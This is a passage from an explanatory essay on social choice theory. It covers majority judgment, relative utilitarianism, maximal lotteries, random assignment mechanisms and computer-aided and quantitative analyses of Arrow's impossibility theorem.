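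Voters can also harm their own side by taking part. Suppose three more members join the first vote and grade A Poor and the other options Reject. A's median falls from Good to Poor while B's stays at Fair, so B wins. The three newcomers prefer A, so they would have done better not to vote. Balinski and Laraki reply that this problem matters little in practice, and that it also affects every method that always elects a candidate who beats each of the others.

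Another objection is that majority judgment can overrule a majority. In the second grading, B wins although seven of the eleven members prefer A. Balinski and Laraki answer that majority rule ignores how strongly people feel. In the 2012 poll, Hollande did better than Nicolas Sarkozy at every level of the scale, with more grades of Excellent or above, more of Good or above, and so on. Yet the same totals could have arisen if 60% of voters had slightly preferred Sarkozy and 26% had preferred Hollande, mostly by a wide margin, in which case majority rule would have elected Sarkozy.

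### Whether grades mean the same to everyone

That argument works only if Good means the same to Hollande's supporters as to Sarkozy's. The committee's two gradings could even express identical opinions, if the ABC voters graded more generously in the second and the CAB voters more strictly. The winner would then depend on how members use the grades.

In *Grading in Groups*, Morreau gives an example with two job candidates and two graders. Mr Easy awards a B for scores as low as 60%. Ms Measly requires 85% for a B and may give a D for 65%.

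| Candidate | Easy | Measly |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | 63%, B | 88%, B |
| Jill | 89%, B | 64%, D |

Jack has the better grades, although Jill's scores are higher in total.

Morreau calls a grading rule sound if, whenever it ranks one item above another, that ranking reflects the graders' underlying opinions. A rule can be sound and satisfy Arrow's conditions when everyone is known to use the same thresholds for the grades. But Morreau proves that, under plausible assumptions, no rule can do both when each grader might have any thresholds. Any two gradings with the same rankings might then express the same opinions, so grades convey no more than rankings do, and a close relative of Arrow's theorem applies.

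Real groups usually fall between these extremes. Defining the grades in words helps, but people disagree about what counts as "very good". *The wisdom of collective grading* notes that when a group's members have varied knowledge, they will often understand grades differently too.

Balinski and Laraki agree that voters need a common language, but reply that other ballots are no better in this respect. They argue that two voters who rank the same candidate first may have very different opinions of that candidate, and that two grades of Excellent have more in common than two first places. That seems right, but majority judgment depends more on shared meaning because it treats one voter's Good as higher than another's Fair, a comparison that pairwise majority never makes.

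Voters may also adjust their grades to the options on offer. Suppose C withdraws after the second grading, and each member grades their preferred remaining option Excellent and the other Reject. A then wins with seven grades of Excellent, so the withdrawal of a losing option has changed the winner from B to A. Median grading still satisfies the restated IIA, because that condition keeps the options fixed.

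Balinski and Laraki accept that their method avoids this only if people grade on an absolute scale, so they ask voters what kind of president each candidate would be. In 2002, a left-wing voter could be delighted to see Jacques Chirac defeat Jean-Marie Le Pen and still grade Chirac Poor.

### Evidence from elections and juries

Most of the evidence on majority judgment comes from Balinski and Laraki, who promote it. The evidence suggests that many people grade on an absolute scale, at least when little is at stake. In an experiment alongside the 2007 French presidential election, about half of 1,733 voters gave none of the twelve candidates the top grade. In a 2012 poll, two thirds of respondents gave none of the ten candidates the top grade.

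The Pew Research Center asked Americans four times in 2016 what kind of president Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump would be. Each time, Clinton's median rating was Average and Trump's was Poor, even though their main rivals dropped out between the second survey and the third.

The stakes were higher in 2015, when sixteen members of a Paris university's doctoral council graded three candidates for a fellowship A, B or C. Only five members used just As and Cs, so most did not exaggerate as much as they could have. But every member gave at least one candidate an A, as they would if they were grading the candidates against one another. The grades of sixteen colleagues are also weak evidence of how millions would vote in a bitter election.

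In the final of LaPrimaire.org, an online contest to choose an independent candidate for the 2017 French presidential election, 32,685 people voted by majority judgment. The vote shows that people can use such a ballot, but it was an easy test of the counting rule. Each finalist did better at every level of the scale than those ranked below, so adding up points would have produced the same order. The choice of method mattered more in the 2012 poll. Bayrou came fifth on first choices but second under majority judgment, while Marine Le Pen fell from third to eighth.

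Approval voting is majority judgment with only two grades. If the committee's members approve of every option they consider Good or better, A wins the first grading with seven approvals and B wins the second with nine. In an experiment during the 2002 French presidential election, 2,587 voters cast 813 different approval ballots for 16 candidates, so many used the freedom to approve of several candidates. But two grades often can't separate the leading options. In 2015 a jury of six graded six applicants for doctoral fellowships on a five-point scale. If the jurors had instead approved of everyone they graded Good or better, the top two applicants would have tied, and so would the next three.

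Adding levels to a grading scale doesn't help if judges rarely use them. At a 2006 wine competition near Bordeaux, 97% of the grades fell in three of the five levels.

### Comparing utilities between people

Grades are ordered, but the gaps between them have no defined size. If the five grades are worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, B wins the committee's first grading by 30 to 26. If they are worth 10, 9, 2, 1 and 0, A wins by 68 to 54. To add up scores, a designer needs numbers whose differences are meaningful.

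In 1970 Sen worked out what utilities make possible. Each person i has a utility function Uᵢ that gives every option a number, and a rule turns the list (U₁, …, Uₙ) into a collective ranking. An assumption about what the numbers mean determines which changes to them must leave the ranking unchanged.

| Information the numbers carry | Changes that must not matter | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
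| Each person's order | Any increasing transformation, different for each person | Nothing beyond Arrow's framework |
| Each person's differences | Uᵢ becomes aᵢUᵢ + bᵢ, with aᵢ > 0 | Nothing beyond Arrow's framework |
| Levels, comparable between people | The same increasing transformation for everyone | Median grading, or helping the worst-off |
| Differences, comparable between people | Uᵢ becomes aUᵢ + bᵢ, with a > 0 | Maximising total utility |

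The second row is Sen's impossibility result for utilities measured only on each person's own scale. Under IIA, the comparison of x and y can use only each person's numbers for those two options. The zero point and unit of each scale are arbitrary, and changing them can turn a person's two numbers into any other two in the same order. That leaves only each person's ordering of x and y to use, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

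Suppose the ABC and BCA voters value their first, second and third choices at 10, 6 and 0, while the CAB voters value C at 10, A at 6 and B at 2. B has the highest total, with 74 to A's 62 and C's 44. B is also best for the worst-off member, who gets 2 under B but 0 under A or C.

If differences are comparable but levels aren't, we may add 10 to every number on the BCA voters' scales. Each option's total rises by 40, so B still leads. But the lowest number under A is now 6, which makes A the best option for the worst-off, so a rule that favours the worst-off makes no sense. If only levels are comparable, we may cube everyone's numbers instead. B is still best for the worst-off, but A now has the higher total, by 5,432 to 5,096.

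John Rawls's difference principle, which gives priority to the worst-off, therefore needs comparable levels, while classical utilitarianism needs comparable differences.

### Relative utilitarianism

Money is one way to compare how strongly different people prefer one option to another, but it gives the rich more weight. Relative utilitarianism sets each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1, then adds up everyone's values for each option. The values in between come from people's attitudes to risk. If a voter who ranks A above B and B above C finds B as good as a lottery with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C, B is worth 0.6 to that voter. This assumes people's preferences over lotteries follow the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, under which each person ranks lotteries by expected utility.

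If every member of the committee puts their middle option at 0.5, A scores 6, B 6.5 and C 4, which are half the Borda scores. But if the ABC voters put B at 0.3, B falls to 5.5 and A wins. The rule thus replaces Borda's assumption of equal gaps with the gaps voters report. As under Borda, voters can gain by misreporting. If the ABC voters value B at 0.5, two of them can make A win by reporting 0 for B instead.

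Balinski and Laraki object that this scaling erases absolute judgements, because a voter's favourite gets 1 whether that voter admires it or barely tolerates it. The scaling also gives someone who hardly cares about the outcome as much influence as someone whose livelihood depends on it. The designer has imposed this comparison between people and needs to justify it.

Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens provided one in 1999 by deriving the rule from axioms. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) describes their central axiom, independence of redundant alternatives. An option is redundant if a single lottery over the other options is exactly as good for everyone. For example, D is redundant if all eleven members find it exactly as good as a coin toss between A and B. The axiom says that if every option outside a set is redundant, the collective ranking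 of that set must depend only on people's preferences within it. Their theorem doesn't cover groups in which some people have identical or exactly opposite preferences, and members of the same bloc on the committee may have identical ones.

### Which options set the scale

Peitler and Schlag derive relative utilitarianism from conditions closer to Arrow's. They split Arrow's independence requirement in two, using "menu" for the options that are currently available:

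- **Unavailable options.** The ranking of the menu must not depend on preferences about options outside it.
- **Menu independence.** Removing options from the menu must not change the ranking of the rest.

Together these independence conditions imply IIA, because we can shrink the menu to x and y and then ignore everything else. Peitler and Schlag also require that the collective preference follow the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, treat people alike, and satisfy strong Pareto. No rule meets all these requirements, so they relax each independence condition in turn.

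Both relaxations rely on the idea of a comparable option. An option is comparable to a set if each person finds it exactly as good as some lottery over the set. The lottery may differ from person to person, so every redundant option is comparable, but not every comparable option is redundant. If everyone on the committee valued a compromise D at 0.9, D would be comparable to A, B and C but not redundant, because no single lottery over those three is worth 0.9 to everybody.

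The weaker form of menu independence covers only the removal of comparable options. Under it, the only possible rule is relative utilitarianism, with each person's 0 and 1 set by the worst and best options on the menu. Alternatively, the designer can keep full menu independence and ignore preferences about unavailable options only when those options are comparable to the remaining possible ones. Each person's 0 and 1 are then set by the worst and best of all possible options, available or not. Both results assume at least 2n + 4 possible options for n people, or 26 for the committee. With fewer than 2n + 1, other rules also satisfy the axioms.

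The proof starts from John Harsanyi's theorem that a collective preference of this kind must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. It then adds one option for each person that is as good as the menu's best for that person and as bad as its worst for everyone else. The rule treats people alike, so it must be indifferent between these added options, and the weights must therefore be equal. Removing the added options changes nothing because they are comparable.

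Adding D to the committee's menu leaves B ahead of A by 6.5 to 6 under both versions, whereas under Borda it would tie them. If C withdraws, the two versions pick different winners. One sets the scale using only the options on the menu, so each member's two remaining options are worth 1 and 0, and A wins by 7 to 4. The other uses all possible options, including C, and B wins.

Peitler and Schlag borrow an example from David Pearce in which four of five children would each get 1,001 toys instead of 1,000 if the fifth were left to die of a curable illness. On a menu of these two options, the menu version gives 4 points to letting the child die and 1 to the cure. Under the other version, if the possible options include ones in which each of the other children dies instead, the extra toy is worth almost nothing by comparison and the cure wins. Peitler and Schlag therefore recommend the other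 version for public policy. They recommend the menu version for bargaining, where fairness depends on what the parties can achieve.

In one application of the policy version, a monopolist could charge students $20 and adults $35, or everyone $30. Consumer surplus, which measures gains in money, is $82,500 under the single price and $71,250 under separate prices. On a scale from 0 for no benefit to 1 for the benefit of buying at cost, the single price reduces a student's utility from 0.25 to 0.06 and raises an adult's from 0.25 to 0.33. Relative utilitarianism therefore favours separate prices if there are as many students as adults, and the single price if students make up less than about 29% of consumers.

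The result still depends on which options count as possible. Suppose someone adds an option E to the committee's list. The BCA voters think E is as far below A as A is below B, and everyone else rates it equal to their current worst option. A's score from each BCA voter rises from 0 to 0.5, so A overtakes B by 8 to 6.5, even though E scores 0. Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner who can tailor the context to each case could justify almost any choice. A designer who uses the policy version should therefore settle the list of possible options before anyone knows whom it will favour.

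## Using lotteries

Relative utilitarianism uses imaginary lotteries to measure what people want, but a group can also use a real lottery to make its decision. A lottery rule turns the ballots into a probability for each option, and a draw then picks the winner. Brandt (2017) points out in *Rolling the Dice* that when two people disagree about two options, a rule that names a winner without using chance must favour one of the people or one of the options.

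Strategy-proofness needs a new definition here because voters now compare lotteries. In 1977 Gibbard called a lottery rule strategy-proof if no false ballot can raise a voter's expected utility, whatever the other voters report and whichever utilities are consistent with the voter's true ranking.

### Random dictatorship

Gibbard proved that when ballots have no ties, every strategy-proof lottery rule is a probability mixture of rules that are each either unilateral or duple. A unilateral rule depends on only one person's ballot, while a duple rule allows only two fixed options to win. A mixture picks one of these rules at random, with fixed probabilities, and applies it.

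For example, the committee could draw two options from a hat and decide between them by majority vote. This is strategy-proof because majority voting between two options is. With the committee's preferences, each option wins one of the three possible contests, so each has a 1/3 chance of being chosen. But the committee might draw B and C, and have to choose one of them, even when everyone prefers A to both.

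Ex post efficiency rules this out, because it requires an option to have no chance of winning if everyone prefers some other option to it. With three or more options, and every strict ranking allowed, strategy-proofness and ex post efficiency leave only mixtures of dictatorships. Duple rules fail because everyone may prefer a third option to the two that the rule can choose. Under a unilateral rule, only one voter's ballot counts. If that voter ranks x above y, y must have no chance when all the others do too. The others' ballots don't affect the result, so y has no chance however they vote. The one voter's favourite therefore always wins.

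If the rule must also treat voters alike, each has the same chance of being the dictator. The group draws one ballot at random and elects its top option. On the committee, under this random dictatorship, A wins with probability 5/11, B with probability 4/11 and C with probability 2/11.

Every member has equal influence, and the two CAB voters sometimes get their favourite, which they never would under plurality. But C can win even though nine of the eleven members prefer B to it. The rule also can't choose a compromise that is nobody's favourite. Suppose somebody proposes D again, which every member ranks second and values at 0.9 on relative utilitarianism's scale from 0 to 1. D can't win, yet everyone would prefer it to the draw. Even the ABC voters, whose favourite is the most likely winner, can expect at most 0.78 from the draw.

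Gibbard proved that if a strategy-proof rule never picks a lottery when everyone would prefer another one, it has a single fixed dictator. He considered all mixtures of unilateral and duple rules "grossly defective" for community decisions. Brandt is more positive about random dictatorship because it is at least fair to voters. That seems a good defence when people could reasonably take turns, but a weaker one when a compromise would suit everybody.

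Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, requires only that voters with certain utilities can't gain by misreporting their preferences. One of Lederer's rules elects an option outright if all but at most k voters rank it first, and otherwise draws a ballot at random and elects its first choice. Suppose k is 1, and nine of the eleven members rank A first, one ranks the options BAC and one ranks C first. If the BAC voter is honest, B and C each have a 1/11 chance. Ranking A first would make A certain to win, so the voter would give up a 1/11 chance of B to avoid a 1/11 chance of C. The voter gains nothing by doing this if they prefer B to A at least as strongly as A to C.

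In general, voters do best by being honest under this rule if the gap between their first and second choices is at least k times the gap between their second and last. Lederer also found that if the rule must be ex post efficient and deter lies even from voters who are nearly indifferent between their top two options, it can't guarantee an option much more than its share of first places.

### Maximal lotteries

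A designer who gives up strategy-proofness can make better use of the ballots. Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984 independently proposed choosing a lottery by solving a game. In this game, two players each name an option without seeing the other's choice. If they name x and y, the player who named x receives M(x, y) from the other, where M(x, y) is the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. If M(x, y) is negative, the player who named x pays the other instead.

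A maximal lottery is an optimal way to play this game at random. It gives each option x a probability p(x) such that, for every option y,

Σₓ p(x)M(x, y) ≥ 0.

John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that there is a lottery over the options that no option beats on average. There is only one such lottery when the number of voters is odd and nobody is indifferent. If one option beats all the others, it wins with certainty.

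With the committee's margins of 3 for A over B, 7 for B over C and 1 for C over A, the maximal lottery gives A a probability of 7/11, B 1/11 and C 3/11.

| Opposing option | Lottery's average margin |
|---|---|
| A | 1/11 × (−3) + 3/11 × 1 = 0 |
| B | 7/11 × 3 + 3/11 × (−7) = 0 |
| C | 7/11 × (−1) + 1/11 × 7 = 0 |

In a three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The result can look odd because C is three times as likely to win as B, although nine of the eleven members prefer B to C. In the game, a player who names C gains only 1 against A but loses 7 against B, so a small chance of B is enough to deter that choice. This explanation may not satisfy the nine members who prefer B.

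The best argument for maximal lotteries concerns how they behave when the voters or options change. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, proved that, given some mild technical conditions, no other rule satisfies both of these axioms:

- **Population-consistency.** If two separate groups would each choose the same lottery, they also choose it when they vote together.
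- **Composition-consistency.** Adding near copies of an option doesn't affect the other options' chances. The copies share the original's probability in the proportions they would get if they were the only options.

When A's supporters nominated the near copy A′, A overtook B under the Borda count. The maximal lottery stays the same and gives A′ no chance of winning, because everyone prefers A to A′. Random dictatorship satisfies population-consistency but not composition-consistency. Without lotteries, no rule satisfies both axioms under the same technical conditions.

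The original theorem described an electorate only by the share of voters with each ranking. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) extended it to finite numbers of voters, but their version still assumes an unlimited supply of possible options. They found that for any fixed list of four or more options, other rules can also satisfy both axioms.

### Recovering Arrow's axioms

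In his 1951 book, Arrow mentioned that a broader idea of rationality that took account of probabilities might resolve the paradox. Brandl and Brandt (2017) work out a version of this idea in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*. They look for a collective preference over all lotteries, including the one in which A is certain to win.

One approach using lotteries keeps the Pareto principle and IIA, restated for lotteries, and strengthens non-dictatorship so that the rule must treat everyone alike. Preferences need not be transitive, but they must be continuous, so tiny changes in the probabilities never reverse a strict preference, and convex, so mixing two lotteries that are better than a third gives another that is better. Together with a symmetry condition, these assumptions ensure that there is always an unbeaten lottery, even when preferences form cycles.

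People may rank the options themselves in any order, but the result severely restricts how they compare lotteries. With at least four options, the axioms are compatible only if everyone prefers whichever lottery is more likely to produce the better option when both are drawn independently. With at least five options, exactly one rule then satisfies the axioms. It prefers lottery p to lottery q when

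Σₓ,ᵧ p(x)q(y)M(x, y) > 0,

and the lotteries it leaves unbeaten are the maximal ones.

Under this restriction, preferences over lotteries can't reflect how strongly a voter feels. A voter who ranks the options ABC must prefer a lottery with a 2/3 chance of A and a 1/3 chance of C to a certain win for B, even if B is nearly as good as A and C is a disaster. Individual preferences can also form cycles. Someone who ranks four options ABCD prefers a certain C to a lottery with a 2/5 chance of A and a 3/5 chance of D, prefers that lottery to one with a 3/5 chance of B and a 2/5 chance of D, and prefers this second lottery to a certain C.

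Brandl and Brandt cite experiments in which people compared lotteries this way. But if people can have any preferences that follow expected utility, the impossibility returns, even when the collective preference may form cycles. So lotteries avoid the impossibility only if the designer also gives up transitivity and assumes that voters ignore how much better one option is than another. That assumption is hard to defend when one of the options is disastrous.

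IIA also guarantees less in this setting than voters might expect. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives an example in which adding a third option raises another option's chance under maximal lotteries from 0 to 1/3. On the committee, B has no chance against A alone but a 1/11 chance once C is added. The collective preference still ranks A above B, as IIA requires, but B now has a chance because it beats C.

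*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses Brandl and Brandt's theorem to argue for using maximal lotteries to align AI models with people's differing preferences.

### Assigning places by lottery

Lotteries are more familiar as a way to share out rooms or school places. In random serial dictatorship, people take turns choosing in a random order, as in the simplest mechanism for schools. It is strategy-proof and ex post efficient, and it gives people with the same preferences the same chances.

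Yet everyone may prefer another lottery. Suppose four students choose in random order between two single rooms. Two prefer the east room and two the west, but all would take either. Each student has a 1/4 chance of choosing first and getting their favourite. They also have a 1/4 chance of choosing second, and then a 2/3 chance that the student ahead prefers the other room and leaves them their favourite. Their total chance of getting their favourite is therefore 1/4 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 5/12.

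| Mechanism | Favourite room | Other room | No room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/2 |
| Probabilistic serial | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

*A new solution to the random assignment problem* (Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2001) introduces the second mechanism, which treats each room as a stock of probability. All students take probability from their favourite room at the same speed, and move to their next choice when it runs out. The share of a room that a student collects is their chance of getting that room in the final draw. In this example, each room is the favourite of two students, who take half of it each.

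Probabilistic serial is ordinally efficient, meaning that no other lottery could raise somebody's chance of getting one of their top k choices, for some k, without lowering such a chance for anyone. It also ensures that nobody would prefer another person's chances to their own. But it isn't strategy-proof. Suppose three students rank three rooms XYZ, YXZ and YZX. If all are honest, the first gets X with probability 3/4 and Z with probability 1/4. If that student instead reports YXZ, the probabilities become 1/2 for X, 1/3 for Y and 1/6 for Z. Lying therefore benefits a student who likes Y almost as much as X and badly wants to avoid Z.

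Bogomolnaia and Moulin showed that, in general, no mechanism is ordinally efficient and strategy-proof and also treats people with the same preferences equally. But Moulin and Bogomolnaia (2002), in *A simple random assignment problem with a unique solution*, found that probabilistic serial meets all three requirements in the special case where everyone ranks the places in the same order and people disagree only about which places are worse than getting nothing.

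In assigning objects to people, settling for ex post efficiency leaves more choice of mechanism than it does in voting. *The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness* (Ben Zaquen and Holzman, 2026) determines when random serial dictatorship is the only mechanism that is ex post efficient and strategy-proof and treats equals equally. It is the only one with two or three people, and with four people and four objects. With four people and any other number of objects, or with five or more people, other mechanisms also have all three properties, so a designer can look for a better one among them.

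The choice between the two mechanisms depends partly on what participants know about each other's preferences. The student who reports YXZ lowers their chance of X from 3/4 to 1/2, which is unwise unless they know that the others want Y. When participants know little, the efficiency of probabilistic serial may be worth the risk that some of them report dishonestly.

### Objections to deciding by lot

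Brandl and colleagues accept that choosing a president by lottery would be highly controversial. They think lotteries suit decisions that a group makes often, such as where colleagues have lunch, because luck then tends to even out. They also point out that maximal lotteries use much less chance than random dictatorship, which leaves the result to chance unless everyone has the same favourite. A maximal lottery needs chance only when every option loses to some other. In simulations with up to 30 options, on average fewer than four had any chance of winning. If the options are divisible, the group needn't hold a draw. It could spend 7/11 of a budget on A, 1/11 on B and 3/11 on C.

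A lottery may not settle the matter. If the committee draws C, nine members prefer B and may ask for another draw. The majority cycle creates the same problem without a lottery, but a lottery makes it easier to demand another try.

Members can also dispute the probabilities before the draw. The six who prefer C to A would be happier if 1/11 of the probability moved from A to C. No option beats the maximal lottery on average, but Brandt notes that a majority can overturn any lottery in favour of another when no option beats all the others. The committee therefore needs to commit to the rule, and to a single draw, before anyone sees the ballots.

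Maximal lotteries can also reward voters for falsely ranking their favourite lower. If one of the five ABC voters reports BAC, A's margin over B falls from 3 to 1, and the lottery becomes A 7/9, B 1/9 and C 1/9. The chance of the voter's favourite, A, rises from 7/11 to 7/9, and the chance of their last choice, C, falls from 3/11 to 1/9, so the voter gains whatever their utilities are.

Brandl and colleagues reply that nobody can manipulate the rule when one option beats all the others. That is true if voters compare lotteries by which is more likely to give the better option, but not if they maximise expected utility. Suppose one of the four BCA voters now prefers BAC. A then beats both B and C, the latter by 6 to 5, so it wins for certain. This voter can restore the original lottery by still reporting BCA. That gives B a 1/11 chance and C a 3/11 chance, which the voter prefers to a certain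 win for A if their preference for B over A is more than three times as strong as their preference for A over C.

The lottery can be very sensitive. In the same example, one honest change of mind raises A's chance from 7/11 to 1. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), which uses these lotteries to compare AI models, addresses this sensitivity by choosing a lottery that does as well as possible against the worst plausible mix of people.

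Replacing maximal lotteries with another majority-based rule won't remove the incentive to lie when there are four or more options. Lederer proved that, with that many options, voters can manipulate any rule that elects an option whenever it beats all the others, even if each ranking can come with only one set of utilities. With three options, one rule partly solves the problem. It elects the option that beats both others if there is one, and otherwise gives all three an equal chance. Honesty is then always best for voters who value their second choice exactly halfway between their first and third. At the committee's profile, this rule would give A, B and C a 1/3 chance each.

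## Measuring how strong an axiom is and how often a rule breaks it

A rule fails an axiom whether it breaks the axiom once or constantly. To compare relaxations, a designer also needs to know where a set of axioms conflicts, how much each axiom excludes, and how often and how badly a rule breaks each one.

### Finding a clash by computer

*Computer-aided proofs of Arrow's and other impossibility theorems* (Tang and Lin, 2009) reduced Arrow's theorem to a case that a computer can check. Tang and Lin proved by hand that if some rule met all the axioms for a larger number of voters or options, another rule would meet them with one fewer voter or option, so it is enough to check two voters and three options. With strict rankings, that case has 36 profiles and 6³⁶ (about 10²⁸) possible rules, far too many to list. But a program that abandoned each partly built rule as soon as it broke weak Pareto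 or IIA finished in under a second. Only two rules satisfied both axioms, one with each voter as dictator.

Tang and Lin also used a satisfiability solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true. In *Computer-aided Methods for Social Choice Theory*, Geist and Peters explain the method with three voters, three options and two axioms: strategy-proofness and the majority criterion, under which an option wins if more than half the voters rank it first.

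1. **Variables.** For each profile and option, a true-or-false variable represents the statement that the option wins there. With 216 profiles and three options, there are 648 variables.
2. **Clauses.** Each requirement becomes a set of short statements joined by "or". For example, "A wins or B wins or C wins" ensures that a profile has a winner. If a voter prefers A to B and can turn one profile into another by lying, strategy-proofness becomes "B doesn't win at the first profile, or A doesn't win at the second".
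3. **Solving.** The solver looks for values that make all 12,048 clauses true. Any solution would be a complete voting rule, listed profile by profile. Here the solver shows in under a second that there is none.
4. **Extraction.** A second program finds a minimal unsatisfiable set, a group of clashing clauses that would become consistent if any one of them were dropped.

The minimal set has nine clauses about five profiles, short enough to rewrite as an ordinary proof. Suppose the three voters hold the committee's ballots, ABC, BCA and CAB. If A won, the BCA voter, who prefers C to A, could report CAB and make C win by majority. If C won, the ABC voter, who prefers B to C, could report BAC and make B win. So B must win.

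Now suppose the second voter's true ranking is BAC. If A or C won, this voter could report BCA and get B, as we have just seen. If B won, the CAB voter could report ABC and make A win. So no option can win at this profile.

A designer can use this to see which ballots cause the conflict. But excluding one problematic profile may not remove the conflict, because a formula can contain many minimal sets. Here, relabelling the options produces others.

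The main limit is that each formula covers a fixed number of voters and options. The committee of eleven would need over a billion variables even without ties. Covering larger cases requires proving a step like Tang and Lin's. Geist and Peters extend their example to more options by placing the new ones at the bottom of every ballot. They know of no similar step for more voters, except by using the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which already implies the result. In some problems no such step exists, because the conflict arises only with an odd number of voters.

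Richer logical languages can express more general axioms, but they make automatic proof much harder. According to *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016), Umberto Grandi and Ulle Endriss tried to generate proofs of Arrow's theorem in one such language and failed outside minimal cases.

Solvers have been more useful for finding new theorems than for confirming old ones. Tang and Lin listed every rule that satisfies IIA in their smallest case. There were few enough to inspect one by one, and the pattern they saw led them to a theorem that implies both Arrow's and Wilson's. Chatterjee and Sen (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Social Choice Theory*, find some traditional proofs of the known theorems more insightful than the computer's, but they know of no Arrow-type result besides Tang and Lin's that uses IIA alone.

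*Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory* (Geist and Endriss, 2011) presents a program that takes a list of axioms for extending a ranking of single objects to sets of objects, and searches exhaustively for combinations that conflict. For lottery rules, *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving* (2016) uses a solver that handles arithmetic as well as logic, and concludes that people would have been unlikely to find the proof unaided.

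### Counting the rules an axiom excludes

A minimal set shows that axioms clash but not how much each one contributes. Endriss and Schmidtlein (2025), in *What's in an axiom?*, define an axiom's strength as the share of all possible voting rules that it excludes:

strength(A) = 1 − (number of rules that satisfy A) / (number of all rules)

In their model, a rule picks one or more winners at every profile. With two voters and two options, there are four profiles and three possible outcomes (either option or a tie), so there are 3⁴ = 81 possible rules. Their example combines anonymity and neutrality with resoluteness, which forbids ties. When the two voters disagree, anonymity and neutrality require a tie, so no rule satisfies all three axioms.

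| Axiom | Rules that satisfy it | Strength | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | 27 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Neutrality | 9 | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| Resoluteness | 16 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

The last column divides responsibility for the impossibility by the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a team's earnings among its members. We add the axioms one at a time, note how much each raises the combined strength, and average over every possible order. For k axioms,

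contribution(A) = (1/k!) × Σ [strength(A and the axioms before it) − strength(the axioms before it)],

where the sum covers all k! orders. Anonymity excludes 54 rules if it comes first, but only four if it comes last, because the other two axioms have already excluded the rest.

The measure can contradict intuition. Condorcet consistency requires a rule to elect any option that beats each of the others head to head. Plurality and Borda both fail it, while nearly every familiar rule is neutral, so Condorcet consistency seems much stronger than neutrality. With three voters and three options, it is stronger, because it fixes the winner at 204 of the 216 profiles and leaves only 12 open. Neutrality leaves 36 open, because the designer can choose the winners at the 36 profiles where the first voter reports ABC, and renaming the options then determines the rest.

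With four options, the order reverses. Of 13,824 profiles, neutrality leaves the outcome open in 576 and Condorcet consistency leaves it open in 1,536, so neutrality excludes more rules. Adding options creates more ways to rename them and makes it more common for no option to beat all the others. Endriss and Schmidtlein show that the same reversal occurs for larger odd numbers of voters.

Counting the rules each axiom excludes probably doesn't show a designer which axiom is more restrictive in practice. The count includes every possible rule, and most are absurd, electing A at one profile and C at a similar one for no reason. Neutrality excludes a vast number of rules that nobody would propose. Condorcet consistency excludes fewer, but they include Borda and plurality, which people use.

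Non-dictatorship is extremely weak in this model because it excludes only one rule per voter, or eleven for the committee. Yet it would be among the last axioms most people gave up. Its weakness is still useful to know, because it means that dropping the axiom would gain the committee only eleven dictatorships.

A designer could instead count only plausible rules, but the result would depend on who chose them. Endriss and Schmidtlein offer their measures as a supplement to arguments about which axioms are desirable, and the measures cannot replace those arguments.

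### Scoring rules on real ballots

In *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025) measure how badly a rule breaks two axioms at a particular profile. They score the rule on each axiom from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

For the IIA score, we remove each of the m candidates in turn and count the ballots again. We then compare the new ranking with the original one, with that candidate struck out, and count the pairs that have changed order:

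IIA score = 1 − (total pairs reversed) / (m × (m − 1)(m − 2)/2)

The denominator is what the total would be if every removal completely reversed the order of the remaining candidates. On the committee, Borda ranks the options BAC. Removing C reverses A and B, removing B reverses A and C, and removing A changes nothing, so Borda scores 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. Plurality ranks them ABC, and only removing B causes a reversal, so it scores 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

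The unanimity score depends on M, the share of voters who agree with the collective ranking on the pair where it has the least support. The score is M/(1 − M) if M is below one half, and 1 otherwise. Borda's least supported comparison is B above A, which four of the eleven committee members agree with, so Borda scores 4/7, or 0.57. Plurality's is A above C, which five members agree with, so plurality scores 5/6, or 0.83.

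Neither score measures quite what Arrow's axiom requires. The IIA score tests what happens when an option is withdrawn, so a rule that follows Ann when there are three options and Bob when there are two can score badly, even though it satisfies IIA in both cases. The unanimity score is 0 if the ranking reverses a unanimous preference, but it reaches 1 only if the ranking agrees with every majority. Borda therefore scores below 1 whenever its ranking contradicts a majority, although it always satisfies weak Pareto.

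Sana and colleagues computed both scores for 1,070 Scottish local elections. These elections use the single transferable vote (STV), which elects candidates who reach a quota, passes on their surplus votes, and eliminates the weakest candidates round by round. One of them, in Renfrewshire in 2022, had five candidates.

| Rule | IIA score | Unanimity score |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| One point for each voter's top two | 0.93 | 1.00 |
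| One point for each voter's top three | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Plurality | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| STV | 0.73 | 0.44 |

Of the 30 pairs that could have been reversed across all the removals, Borda reversed two, plurality six and STV eight. A unanimity score of 0.44 means that only about 31% of voters agreed with the ranking of some pair. All five rules ranked Cathy McEwan first, and she beat every other candidate head to head. The rankings differed only in the lower places, which matter because these wards usually elect three or four councillors.

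Across all the elections, Borda most often had the best score on both measures. It also did well on artificial ballots. This is encouraging for anyone drawn to Borda by Maskin's theorem, but the data favour it in several ways:

- **Partial ballots.** Many voters ranked only as many candidates as there were seats. The study gives unranked candidates no Borda points, and counts a voter who ranked neither of two candidates as half a supporter of each side.
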